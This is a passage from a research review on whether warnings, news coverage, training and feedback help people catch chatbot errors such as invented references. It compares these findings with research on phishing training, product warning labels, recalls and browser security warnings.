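In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) found a clearer benefit from warnings. They showed 419 people 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Six answers were true, six contained small fabrications and six contained large ones. For example, one true answer described something as white. The version with a small fabrication called it pale violet, and the version with a large one called it neon green and mentioned a closely guarded secret of space agencies.

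About half of the participants saw a notice with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". They recognised 32% of the small fabrications, compared with 25% for people who saw no notice, and 57% of the large ones, compared with 48%. Both groups rated the true answers as equally accurate, so the notice helped people tell true answers from false ones without making them suspicious of everything.

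These percentages mean that people who saw the notice recognised an average of about 5.3 of the 12 false answers, compared with about 4.4 for people who didn't see it. Both groups still missed most of the small fabrications. The notice made people more likely to click "dislike" on false answers but had no significant effect on whether they liked or shared them.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation Acceptance* reports another success from a 2025 experiment with 208 Korean adults, in which a warning about hallucinations made people less likely to accept false statements from AI.

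*Fakes of Varying Shades* may have had a better result partly because Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate the accuracy of every answer. Someone using a chatbot to plan a trip doesn't get that prompt. The participants could also recognise many false answers from general knowledge. Nahar and colleagues point out that wanting to find errors doesn't help people who lack the ability or knowledge to find them.

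That could explain much of the disagreement between these experiments. With Bo's logic questions, a suspicious person can work through the argument again, but looking at the jars again doesn't help much because many of the beans are hidden. Spearing's readers may have known too little economics, and Kıyak's medical students had no clear error to find. This is only a hypothesis, since none of the four teams varied how much people knew. If it is right, a general warning will do little about invented references unless it gets people to look them up.

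### Naming the weak spot

Blanchard and colleagues noted that none of the studies they reviewed varied the kind of content to see whether people scrutinise riskier material more closely. Researchers at Boston University came close to doing this. According to Scientific American, they warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics before the students used it for related tasks.

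Students who had been alerted to the problem with summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning did not significantly change how often students verified the mathematics, which remained rare. Some students said they trusted AI's mathematical ability. Others blamed the time limits, which the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the message was "overridden by competing pressures" rather than simply ignored.

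A targeted warning doesn't work equally well for every weakness it names. The students who trusted AI with mathematics may have assumed that a computer program must be good at calculation, a mistake that Bo and colleagues mention. But some may have had good experience with the tool, and a warning about a particular weakness can go out of date when the model improves. The experiment is valuable because it measured verification directly, although students who checked more did not necessarily catch more errors.

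Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, showed warnings beside the AI answers most likely to be wrong. Their 225 participants each classified 30 satellite images, birds or hotel reviews (as genuine or fake) rather than using a chatbot. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answer for each item, and some also saw a note whenever an item belonged to a group that the AI often got wrong. The notes gave the AI's accuracy on that kind of item or named two categories that it often confused.

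Cabrera and colleagues chose two such groups for each task. The AI was correct on 40% of the items in one group, 20% in the other and 95% of the remaining items. They had told participants the AI was 90% accurate overall, though its accuracy on the 30 items was 73%.

The notes clearly helped people correct the AI in only one of the six groups, the one with red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's answers without notes did worse on these birds than people working alone. Those who also saw the notes did about as well as people working alone, so the notes seem to have undone the harm from the AI's advice. Once people knew that the AI confused the two birds, they could look at the picture and decide for themselves.

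The fake reviews were harder to judge by eye, but people could have used the notes to decide when to reverse the AI's answer. For reviews with more than three exclamation marks, the AI was right only 20% of the time. With only two possible answers, anyone who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer on these reviews would have been right 80% of the time. Yet the notes did not significantly improve accuracy on them. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A note such as "choose the opposite answer" might have worked better than an accuracy figure.

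Practice may have helped participants use the notes. Those who judged reviews with the notes started at about the same accuracy as those who saw only the AI's answers, then gained about 18 percentage points over the 30 reviews. Cabrera and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that a single trial can underestimate the effect of a targeted warning.

In two of the three tasks, people with both the AI and these notes were more accurate overall than people working alone, but they didn't significantly outperform people with the AI alone in any task. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, Blanchard and colleagues overstate the results when they credit the notes with improving error verification and appropriate reliance in all three tasks.

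The notes also had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it, even though they changed people's behaviour for the woodpeckers. Spearing's participants changed their opinion of AI but did not clearly change how they used its claims. A warning can therefore work without lowering trust in AI, and researchers who measure only trust can overestimate or underestimate how well it works.

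### Rewards and feedback

If people skip checks because they find checking isn't worth the effort, they should be more careful when they are paid for correct answers or get feedback that reveals how often the AI is wrong. In one of their experiments, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, gave participants cash for correct answers and feedback after each item. Both reduced people's deference to faulty AI, but neither eliminated it, Shaw told Scientific American.

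Shaw and Nave call this deference "cognitive surrender". *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) describes it as adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny, using neither intuition nor careful reasoning, and reports that Shaw and Nave found it raised people's confidence even when the AI was wrong. On the LSAT questions, Bo and colleagues similarly found that people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they had made the right choice. People who have become more confident in an error have little reason to check it.

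The effect of rewards and feedback suggests that people can catch more errors than they usually do, and supports the idea that they weigh effort against stakes, at least in part. The remaining deference is harder to interpret. The rewards may have been too small to justify more effort, people may have been unable to find the other errors, or they may have deferred out of habit.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong. People who received its advice became less willing to admit that they didn't know the answer. Paying them for accuracy restored some of that willingness, but not to the level of people without AI advice. The payments were modest, and larger ones might have worked better. It is also unclear whether an AI that was usually right would have the same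 effect.

People may defer to machines even when they believe the stakes are high. In an experiment described by Scientific American, people labelled images as civilians or enemy combatants and decided whether to fire a missile in a simulated drone attack. A robot then agreed or disagreed with each label at random. Participants' first judgements were mostly accurate, but they usually reversed them when the robot disagreed. They had seen pictures of children and of the damage from drone strikes, and Colin Holbrook, one of the researchers, believes they took the task seriously. A simulation can't reproduce the stakes of a real attack, but the result suggests that indifference probably doesn't explain all deference to machines.

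Outside a laboratory, people get feedback much less often than they did in Shaw and Nave's experiment. Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, told Scientific American that people who never learn the right answer have no reason to question the tool. News about someone else's mistake is a poor substitute for feedback, because a user can't learn from it which of her own answers were wrong.

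### From a notice to a news story

The table compares what people saw in these experiments, when they saw it and what the researchers measured.

| Study | What people saw | When | What researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues | General warning, one line | With the AI's advice | Changes of diagnosis | No clear difference |
| Bo and colleagues | General warning, one line | After each piece of advice | Use of good and bad advice | Better reliance on logic questions, not on jars |
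| Spearing and colleagues | General warning, one line | After the article | Trust in AI and opinions | No clear change in either |
| Spearing and colleagues | Explanation of AI's flaws, 174 or 301 words | Before the article | Trust in AI and opinions | Less trust, no clear change in opinions |
| Nahar and colleagues | General warning, one line | With each answer | Accuracy ratings, likes, dislikes and shares | More false answers recognised, no fewer shared |
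| Boston University, in Scientific American | Targeted warning | Before the tasks | Checks of the AI's output | More checks of summaries, not of mathematics |
| Cabrera and colleagues | Targeted warning | With each item in a weak group | Correct answers | Clear correction in one group of six |
| Shaw and Nave, in Scientific American | Feedback and cash rewards | Feedback after each item | Deference to faulty AI | Less deference, but not none |

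None of these teams tested a real news story. Spearing's 301-word passage came closest, with a headline and examples, but participants read it during an experiment that took about ten minutes. Participants in Longoni and colleagues' experiments read about an algorithm's mistake but never had to use an algorithm themselves.

News has several disadvantages compared with a notice in an experiment. Spearing and colleagues kept each page on the screen for a minimum time, while a newspaper reader can skip to the next story. The notices also concerned the tool that participants were about to use, whereas a lawyer who reads about ChatGPT has to decide whether the story applies to her firm's research product. Companies that post warnings also advertise their products. Blanchard and colleagues mention DoNotPay, which had to pay $193,000 after advertising, without evidence, that its chatbot was equivalent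 to a human lawyer.

People also forget what they read. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* describes five American experiments on how long lessons in resisting misinformation keep working. In the last one, which used videos, the lesson still had its full original effect after 30 days on people who had later received a reminder designed to help them remember it. Among people whose reminder stressed the threat of misinformation instead, about 86% of the effect remained. Many participants dropped out of these studies, up to 60% in one case, and none of the lessons concerned AI errors. But if the same holds for chatbots, a short reminder to look up every reference may change behaviour more than another alarming story about a lawyer.

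In other respects, news may be more powerful than the notices. A story about a named lawyer who lost money and was publicly embarrassed shows what can happen to someone who doesn't check. People may hear such stories for years and discuss them with colleagues, while most participants in these experiments saw one message on one day. News can also reach some people before they first use a tool, when warnings had more effect in Barron and colleagues' button experiments.

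A further problem is that people in the comparison groups may already have been cautious. When Nahar and colleagues ran their experiment in 2024, fake citations had been in the news for months, and many people in the no-warning group had probably heard that chatbots make things up. These experiments therefore measure the effect of one more warning. Kıyak's students may have ignored ChatGPT's advice partly because earlier publicity had made them cautious. Bo and colleagues add that their participants may have guessed that the study was about reliance and become more careful, whichever version of the advice they saw.

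To test publicity itself, researchers could send a real article about invented references to a random half of a large group of chatbot users, then record three months later who looks up the references in a chatbot's answer. If 30% of people would check without the article and 35% would check after reading it, the researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only half of the recipients read and remembered the article, the difference would shrink to 2.5 percentage points and they would need about 5,400 in each group. Kıyak and colleagues had 186 students in total, and an experiment of that size could miss the effect of even a publicity campaign that changed thousands of people's habits.

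## Teaching people about AI errors

A teacher can let people make a mistake with a chatbot, show them the right answer and have them try again, which a one-line notice can't do. Lessons like this have changed people's behaviour on some tasks but not others, and the studies are mostly small. Researchers have much better evidence on training office workers to avoid fraudulent emails, but the largest controlled experiments have found small gains at best.

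### A lesson on hallucinations

*I would have completely trusted the LLM's response* (Li, Liu and colleagues) describes a 2.5-hour lesson from a summer course on AI for high-school students in June 2025. Of the 30 students, 19 agreed to take part in the research. Before the course, all 19 said they understood that language models can produce false information, 14 of them "strongly". But they knew little about when this happens. Only one described the knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends.

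Before the lesson, students spent ten minutes on each of two tasks. They answered four questions about current events, such as whether Beyoncé had come to Chicago on her latest tour. They also took a side in a debate about influencers and found ten links to support it. They worked on a website that included a chatbot and logged their typing and pasting, but could also use other tools. The lesson then covered the knowledge cutoff, invented references, sycophancy and ways to check an answer. Afterwards the students did both tasks again with new questions.

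| Number of students, out of 19 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a chatbot's answer on current events without checking | 8 or 9 (the paper gives both) | 1 |
| Got every current-events question right | 10 | 18 |
| Could describe why models invent references | 3 | 18 |
| Submitted at least one source that doesn't exist | 7 | 4 |

Almost everyone learned why models invent references, but this made much less difference to the references they submitted. Seven students submitted a non-existent source before the lesson. Four of them then stopped, three did it again, and one other student started. A split between stopping and starting at least this uneven would occur about 38% of the time even if the lesson had no effect. Of the four students who submitted a non-existent source after the lesson, three had taken precautions with the current-events questions, so they could check an answer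 when they chose to.

Li and colleagues suggest that effort explains part of the difference. Looking up a concert takes about as long as asking a chatbot, but finding ten sources by hand takes much longer than asking for a list, and opening ten links is tedious. Feedback may also have mattered. The class went over the current-events answers after the first attempt, and four students said they switched to a web search because the chatbot had got an answer wrong. "Last time, LLM lied to me," one wrote. The students received no feedback on their links. Because the task with feedback was also easier to check, the study can't separate the two explanations. Marking the links as well would help separate them.

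Knowledge had also been a poor predictor of behaviour before the lesson. The one student who knew about the chatbot's knowledge cutoff accepted its answers on current events, while 11 of the other 18 checked them or used another tool.

The wording of the chatbot's replies may have mattered more. On the first set of current-events questions, students checked only 3 of the 16 answers that the chatbot stated outright. They checked 3 of the 6 that hinted at out-of-date information and 3 of the 4 that recommended checking. These numbers are small, and the chatbot may have hedged on questions that students would have doubted anyway. But students see a caution about a specific answer just as they are deciding whether to use it.

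The study had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the lesson. The students might have done better on current events because they had already tried the task and seen the answers. The second attempt also had only two current-events questions, which gave them fewer chances to make a mistake. They did it straight after the lesson, in a graded course they had chosen to take. The weak result on citations is more informative, because even in these favourable conditions four students submitted sources that don't exist.

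### Twenty hours of training for doctors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to a computer's advice even when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. It also had to include hands-on practice, according to the trial's registry entry, DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

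Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions as well as conventional resources. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could see ChatGPT's original suggestions, while the rest could see versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT.

Three assessors, who did not know which doctors had received errors, then scored the doctors' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with the original suggestions and 73.3% with the altered ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with the original suggestions and 76.1% with the altered ones.

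These averages understate the harm from each error, because they include the three cases that the researchers did not alter. If the second group did as well as the first on those cases, its first-choice diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. But a tool that is wrong in half of all cases is unusually bad, so a better one would do less harm overall.

This trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect these doctors, but it can't show whether the training helped, because all 44 of them had it. Untrained doctors might also have got about 62% of the altered cases right, or they might have got 40%. To find out, researchers would have to train a random half of the doctors and give the altered suggestions to both halves.

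*Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites research by Waldock and colleagues in which medical students identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy even after training. We can conclude little about the training from this figure without knowing how untrained students would have scored.

Another study of doctors suggests that checking a language model's sources can backfire. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that a model raised 46 doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors also judged whether the sources it cited supported its answer. When the model was right and the doctor had been wrong, a supporting source raised the doctor's chance of switching to the model's answer from 34% to 77%. But when the model was wrong and the doctor had been right, a source that seemed to support the model cut the doctor's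 chance of keeping the right answer from 92% to 35%.

The doctors may have judged some sources to be supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Still, teaching people to look for a supporting citation could make some wrong answers more convincing. Teaching them to look for a source the AI did not choose would be safer.

### What phishing training achieved

Employers have trained staff for years to recognise phishing emails, and they can measure the results by sending fake ones and recording who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American health system. Each employee received roughly one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023.

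The health system divided employees at random into five groups. In the control group, anyone who clicked on the link saw only an error page. In the other four, they saw a training page, which was either a static page of advice or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email they had just fallen for. The training groups clicked on average 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The content of the email made a much bigger difference:

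| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. A separate compulsory annual course made no detectable difference. People who had just finished it clicked about as often as people who were overdue to retake it.

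The effect was small partly because only people who clicked saw a training page. After the first month, that was about one in ten employees, so the 1.7-point average includes many people who had not yet been taught anything. The effect may have been larger on those who had seen a page, but over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them.

Employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who saw one and didn't finish it. Careful people may be more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who completed a static page did no better than those who didn't. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, because an interactive exercise takes more work to finish than a static page, and those who finish it may be unusually careful.

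Other studies have reported much larger gains. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 organisations through a year of fake phishing emails with immediate feedback. The share who fell for them dropped from 8.5% to about 4.2%, though the researchers could not fully rule out other causes. ITPro's *Employee phishing training is working* reports figures from KnowBe4, a company that sells such training, in which the share of employees likely to be fooled fell from about a third to 19% after three months.

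Ho's experiment shows why before-and-after figures can mislead. A company that sent the vacation email in January and the login email in December would see clicks fall from about 31% to under 2%, even if nobody had learned anything. Laboratory studies have also found larger benefits, but volunteers in one of them spent 15 minutes on the training. Such studies may accurately measure how much training helps people who pay attention, but most people in the field experiments closed the page.

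Even the small benefit of phishing training in the field may have little to do with what it teaches. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month study of 14,000 employees in which those who received training clicked on phishing emails more often than those who didn't. They also describe *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up in which training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning of consequences for the next failure. Perhaps people mainly needed a reminder that phishing exists. If lessons on AI errors work the same way, a regular reminder could achieve much of their effect at a fraction of the cost.

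What a training page asks people to do may matter, though. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,341 university employees who received up to 17 fake phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. Those who clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, but clicking and then seeing the training page also seemed to raise the chance of clicking again, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

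Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed this increase, while pages that pointed out the warning signs in the email made it slightly larger. Telling people what to do may work better than telling them what to notice. The evidence is only suggestive, because each fake email had its own training page and the emails differed in other ways too.

General computer security training has changed what people know much more than what they do. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined the results of 69 studies. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and other precursors to behaviour by 1.02 standard deviations, enough to move an average person above about 85% of untrained people. It improved behaviour itself by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move an average person above about 64%, and the confidence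 interval included zero.

The knowledge doesn't last either. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people's scores on security quizzes had fallen back to their starting level after four or five months, and one in which the gains disappeared after a month.

Chatbot users have some advantages over employees facing phishing. Criminals write their emails to get past what people have learned, and the emails arrive when people are busy. A chatbot user chooses when to ask for references and can plan to check them. But an employee who clicks on a simulated phishing email usually learns of the mistake at once, whereas a chatbot user may never learn that a reference was invented.

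### Knowing more about AI

Schools and employers often describe their aim as "AI literacy", which covers knowing how AI works, where it fails and how to use it well. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports four surveys in which most respondents predicted that people who know more about AI would use it more. All 36 executives the researchers questioned at a European insurance company also said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

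Across seven studies, Tully and colleagues generally found that people who knew less about AI were more open to using it. Students who scored lower on a test of AI knowledge were more willing to use AI for their assignments, and in another study people with lower scores reported using it more over the previous six months. People who knew less also tended to consider AI less capable and less ethical, and to fear it more. But AI struck them as more magical when it did something that seemed to need human qualities, such as judging whether a joke is funny. For tasks that don't seem to need such qualities, people who knew more were keener to use AI.

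These findings suggest that explaining how a chatbot works could make people less eager to use it for some tasks and more eager for others. However, Tully and colleagues mostly measured what people already knew, and teaching someone may not have the same effect. They also measured how willing people were to use AI and how often they used it, not whether they caught its mistakes.

In the large Melbourne and KPMG survey, employees with more knowledge of AI and skill with it used it more, which seems to contradict Tully's results. But the survey had people report their own knowledge, whereas Tully and colleagues tested it. Using AI every day may also make people feel knowledgeable.

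Self-assessments are also a weak way to judge a lesson. In an experiment with 313 American adults, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which people acted as a language model in training. Those who did the exercise rated their AI literacy higher afterwards than a control group did (55.2 points compared with 51.4). Yet trust in AI fell in both groups, possibly because the control group's material also discussed AI's limitations. A drop in trust after a lesson could therefore come from the mere mention of AI's flaws, which a short notice could also provide.

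### Lessons that changed what people did

A classroom study produced more encouraging results by giving pupils a routine to practise. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French school for pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned why models make mistakes and discussed common problems in the models' answers. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result, and either rewrote the prompt or asked a follow-up question.

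Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Without telling the pupils, Clerc and colleagues had left important information out of half the prompts, so that the chatbot would probably give a vague or incomplete answer.

The pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at telling the chatbot's good answers from its poor ones, and their own final answers were modestly better. The two groups did not clearly differ in how often they accepted the complete prompts, so the workshop seems to have made pupils more selective rather than generally suspicious.

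The test problems differed from those in the workshop, so the pupils had learned something they could apply elsewhere. But Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to their timetables, not at random, and the classes may have differed from the start. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The test didn't involve looking anything up, so a pupil could have done well on it and still accepted an invented reference. Clerc and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce overreliance.

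Unlike stories about a lawyer's invented cases, the more successful lessons had people practise on an AI's actual output. Clerc's pupils judged real answers and tried to improve them. Li's students answered questions that the chatbot often got wrong, and feedback then showed them which current-events answers were wrong. Feedback also made people defer less to faulty AI in the Wharton experiment.

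Successful teaching also seems to give people one specific thing to do, such as reporting a suspicious email or asking a follow-up question. "Evaluate the output critically" is harder to follow because a busy doctor still has to work out what to do. One of Li's students checked citations more simply, by pasting each title the chatbot suggested into Google to see whether the source existed. This wouldn't show whether the source supported the claim, but it would catch many invented references in a few seconds each.

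No experiment has tested these ingredients separately. The doctors' trial is a reason for caution, since their training also included hands-on practice. Courses for lawyers would be a good place to start. A random half of the class could hear a lecture about *Mata v. Avianca*, while the others looked up every case in an AI-written brief and then learned which invented cases they had missed. Six months later, the organisers could give everyone another brief and count how many invented cases each group caught.

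## What research on warning labels found

Psychologists and engineers spent decades before chatbots testing how people respond to labels on bottles, signs on doors and alerts on screens. One of their studies covered more than 25 million warnings. Many of the studies recorded what people did, whereas surveys about AI seldom record behaviour.

### From the chatbot's maker to the user's next move

*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes how a warning reaches people and changes what they do, using the communication–human information processing model that the psychologist Michael Wogalter and others published in 1999. The model's stages are source, channel, attention, comprehension, beliefs, motivation and behaviour, and a failure at any of them can stop the warning from having an effect. OpenAI's notice under ChatGPT's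 text box, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", could fail at any of these stages.

Who issues a warning affects how much people believe it and how serious they think the hazard is. A warning from OpenAI ought to be believable because the company is admitting that its own product makes mistakes, but users may assume the warning is there to protect the company from lawsuits.

An AI warning label is a line of text on a screen. Sending the message through a second channel as well may help, as a recall of gas water heaters suggests. Owners had to check whether their heater had the recalled thermostat control. *Recall Effectiveness Research* (2003), a review by Heiden Associates for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, reports that 57% of those who heard about the recall from the media and advertising said they checked. Among those who later also received a letter, the figure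 was 74%. The people who got letters may have differed in other ways, but they also learned from the letter that the problem concerned their own heater. People who read a news story about a lawyer's fake citations get no such follow-up about their own use of AI.

Next, the user has to notice the line and then keep her attention on it long enough to read it. Mayhorn and Wogalter, in *Preface to the Special Issue*, treat these as separate steps. Large bold print, strong contrast, coloured borders and placement close to the hazard help people notice a warning. In an experiment by Frantz and colleagues, 98% of people noticed a warning attached to the filing cabinet they were using. ChatGPT's notice is small and plain and sits below the box where the user types, while an invented reference appears in the answer above.

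How well people understand a warning depends partly on its wording. Wogalter and colleagues recommend four components, but ChatGPT's notice has only two, and both are vague. The last column of the table shows what a fuller notice might look like for someone who has asked for references.

| Component | ChatGPT's notice | A fuller notice |
|---|---|---|
| Signal word | None | Caution |
| Hazard | "can make mistakes" | Some of these references may not exist |
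| Consequences | None | Courts have fined lawyers for citing invented cases |
| Instruction | "Check important info" | Search for each title in a library database before you cite it |

A user who understands the notice may not believe that it matters to her. People tend to see familiar products as less hazardous. *On-product Warnings as Reminders* (Smith, 2010) cites a study of 12 products in which people tended to be less likely to read a warning the more familiar the product was (a correlation of −0.66). Knowing of a victim may make people more careful. In a study cited by Wogalter and colleagues, people who had been hurt by a product, or knew of someone who had, said they would take more care. That is encouraging for publicity, but the study measured intentions rather than behaviour.

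The next stage is motivation. The user has to think that checking the answer is worth the trouble before she reaches the last stage and checks it.

The model helps locate a failure, but it doesn't predict how many people will get past each stage. Wogalter and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone had tested whether real-world warnings work. Researchers also disagree about how much the wording matters. Arndt, Ayres and colleagues (2001), in *Human Factors in Product Recall Planning*, argue that signal words and colours have no consistent effect on behaviour as long as people can notice and understand the message. They add that describing a worse injury makes people in a laboratory rate a risk higher but generally doesn't make them more careful.

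Part of this disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Many of the studies that favour explicit wording asked people how dangerous a product seemed or what they intended to do, but Smith observed what people did. His participants installed computer memory, which static electricity can damage, and more of them took the precautions when the product's label was explicit than when it was general. The Boston University students who checked ChatGPT's summaries had also received a specific warning. Specific wording probably helps, but a frightening description of the consequences may not.

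### Goggles at the door

The effort a warning demands has a much clearer effect on compliance. Dingus, Hathaway and Hunn (1991) discreetly observed 920 racquetball players. Signs on the courts' doors and front walls warned of eye injuries and told players to wear eye protection. When the researchers left a box of goggles outside every court, 60% of players wore them, but nobody did when the goggles were at a booth 60 feet (18 metres) away.

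The box may have worked partly as a reminder, since players had to walk past it to reach the court. Even so, the signs had no effect on their own, and 40% of players ignored the signs even when goggles were free and within reach.

The same researchers gave people a cleaning product to use at home for a week, with a label that recommended gloves. About 87% of those who received gloves with the bottle wore them, compared with 25% of those who had to find their own. Arndt and colleagues describe a similar result with a sign warning that a door was broken and could injure people. The sign had almost no effect unless another door was a few feet away.

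People also copy each other. In *Warning compliance*, McKenna (1988) gave students a chemistry task with instructions to wear a mask and gloves. Fewer complied when it took more effort, but seeing one other person comply or not comply also changed what they did. In a later field study of a sign warning that a lift might get stuck, seeing someone take the stairs had a stronger effect. If offices work the same way, a junior lawyer who sees a partner look up every case may learn more from that than from the firm's AI policy.

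A recall of hair dryers lined with asbestos shows how effort can reduce the response at several points, even when most people have heard the news. In a national survey that Heiden Associates summarise, 85% of hair-dryer owners knew about the asbestos, but only 44% of those who knew, or about 37% of all owners, had checked their own dryer. Roughly a fifth of those who checked found asbestos, and 85% of these (27 people) stopped using the dryer.

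Of the 27 people who protected themselves, only five took up the manufacturers' remedy, while nine threw the dryer away and 13 put it aside. Judging the publicity by the number of dryers sent back would have missed the other 22. Counts of court cases likewise leave out the lawyers who changed their habits.

Reducing the effort worked for recalls too. In a study of about 100 recalls from the early 1980s, offering a repair at home was associated with a response rate 14 percentage points higher than asking people to return the product. When Corning recalled an electric coffee percolator in 1976, nearly half of the owners who kept theirs said one reason was that they didn't have another one. Someone who relies on a chatbot to write in a second language may also have no alternative.

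Warnings can also work when ignoring them has an immediate unpleasant consequence. Arndt and colleagues note that campaigns for seat belts and motorcycle helmets mostly failed until governments passed and enforced laws, and that unenforced seat-belt laws did little. People also tend to obey "out of order" signs, because ignoring one usually brings instant disappointment. By contrast, someone who files an invented citation faces no consequence that day and may never face one.

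### What repetition does

A chatbot user may see the same notice thousands of times. The brain responds less to almost anything that keeps recurring without consequence, so she can habituate to the notice without deciding that it is useless.

Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues at Brigham Young University measured this with computer security warnings. In *From Warning to Wallpaper*, they scanned the brains of 25 people using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. They compared ordinary warnings with "polymorphic" ones, which kept changing in appearance. The response in brain regions related to attention fell significantly less for the polymorphic warnings.

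The researchers then put the four designs most resistant to habituation on the personal computers of 80 people and used mouse cursor movements to estimate attention. Again, people habituated less to the changing warnings. But cursor movements and brain scans can only indicate whether people are paying attention. They don't measure whether people make better decisions.

The team's next study, *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), also measured decisions, and over a longer period. It combined brain imaging and eye tracking over a five-day working week with a three-week field experiment. During the week, people's attention to the warnings dropped sharply and recovered only partly between days.

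In the field experiment, people received warnings about the permissions that mobile apps wanted. They heeded the standard warnings substantially less often as the weeks went by. Adherence to polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance, fell much more slowly and was still high after three weeks. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports a 20% benefit from changing the appearance.

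People can also become habituated to a warning they have rarely seen. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment on how habituation to everyday notifications spreads to security warnings that resemble them. This can happen even to people who know the difference between the two. Giving the warnings a different look, or requiring a different action to dismiss them, reduced the problem. On a chatbot's page, a notice about errors may have the same typeface and colour as messages about subscriptions and new features, so users may already be in the habit of ignoring such messages when the notice first appears.

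Wogalter and colleagues cite a study in which people were more likely to notice a warning when they first used a type of product than when they later switched to a similar one. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude may therefore pay little attention to Claude's warning, even if the two make different mistakes.

A familiar warning can still be useful as a reminder. In Smith's experiment, people who spent longer with the manual followed its safety instructions more often. A label on the product increased compliance further, even among people who had already read about the hazard. This is the best argument for keeping a notice under a chatbot's text box, since most users already know about AI errors but forget about them while working. But Smith's participants did the task only once, so the experiment didn't test whether a label still reminds anyone after they have seen it a hundred times.

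### Millions of decisions in web browsers

Studies of web browsers suggest that people don't always ignore what they see often. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013. The warnings filled the window and blocked the website unless people clicked to continue. Some concerned malware (harmful software), some concerned phishing, and others appeared when the browser couldn't verify that it had a secure connection to the right site. The table shows how often people clicked through.

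| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Unverified connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded the malware and phishing warnings, which contradicts the common belief that users click through everything. They may have had good reason to treat the connection warnings differently because, as Herley had argued, nearly all of those were false alarms, often caused by mistakes in setting up legitimate sites. Among Chrome's connection warnings, people were most likely to ignore the most common kind, which Akhawe and Felt took as a sign of fatigue.

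The difference between the browsers is harder to explain by what users knew. Firefox required three clicks to get past a connection warning, and Chrome required one. Firefox also saved the user's decision by default, whereas Chrome repeated the warning on later visits. But the browsers also had different users, who may have visited different sites.

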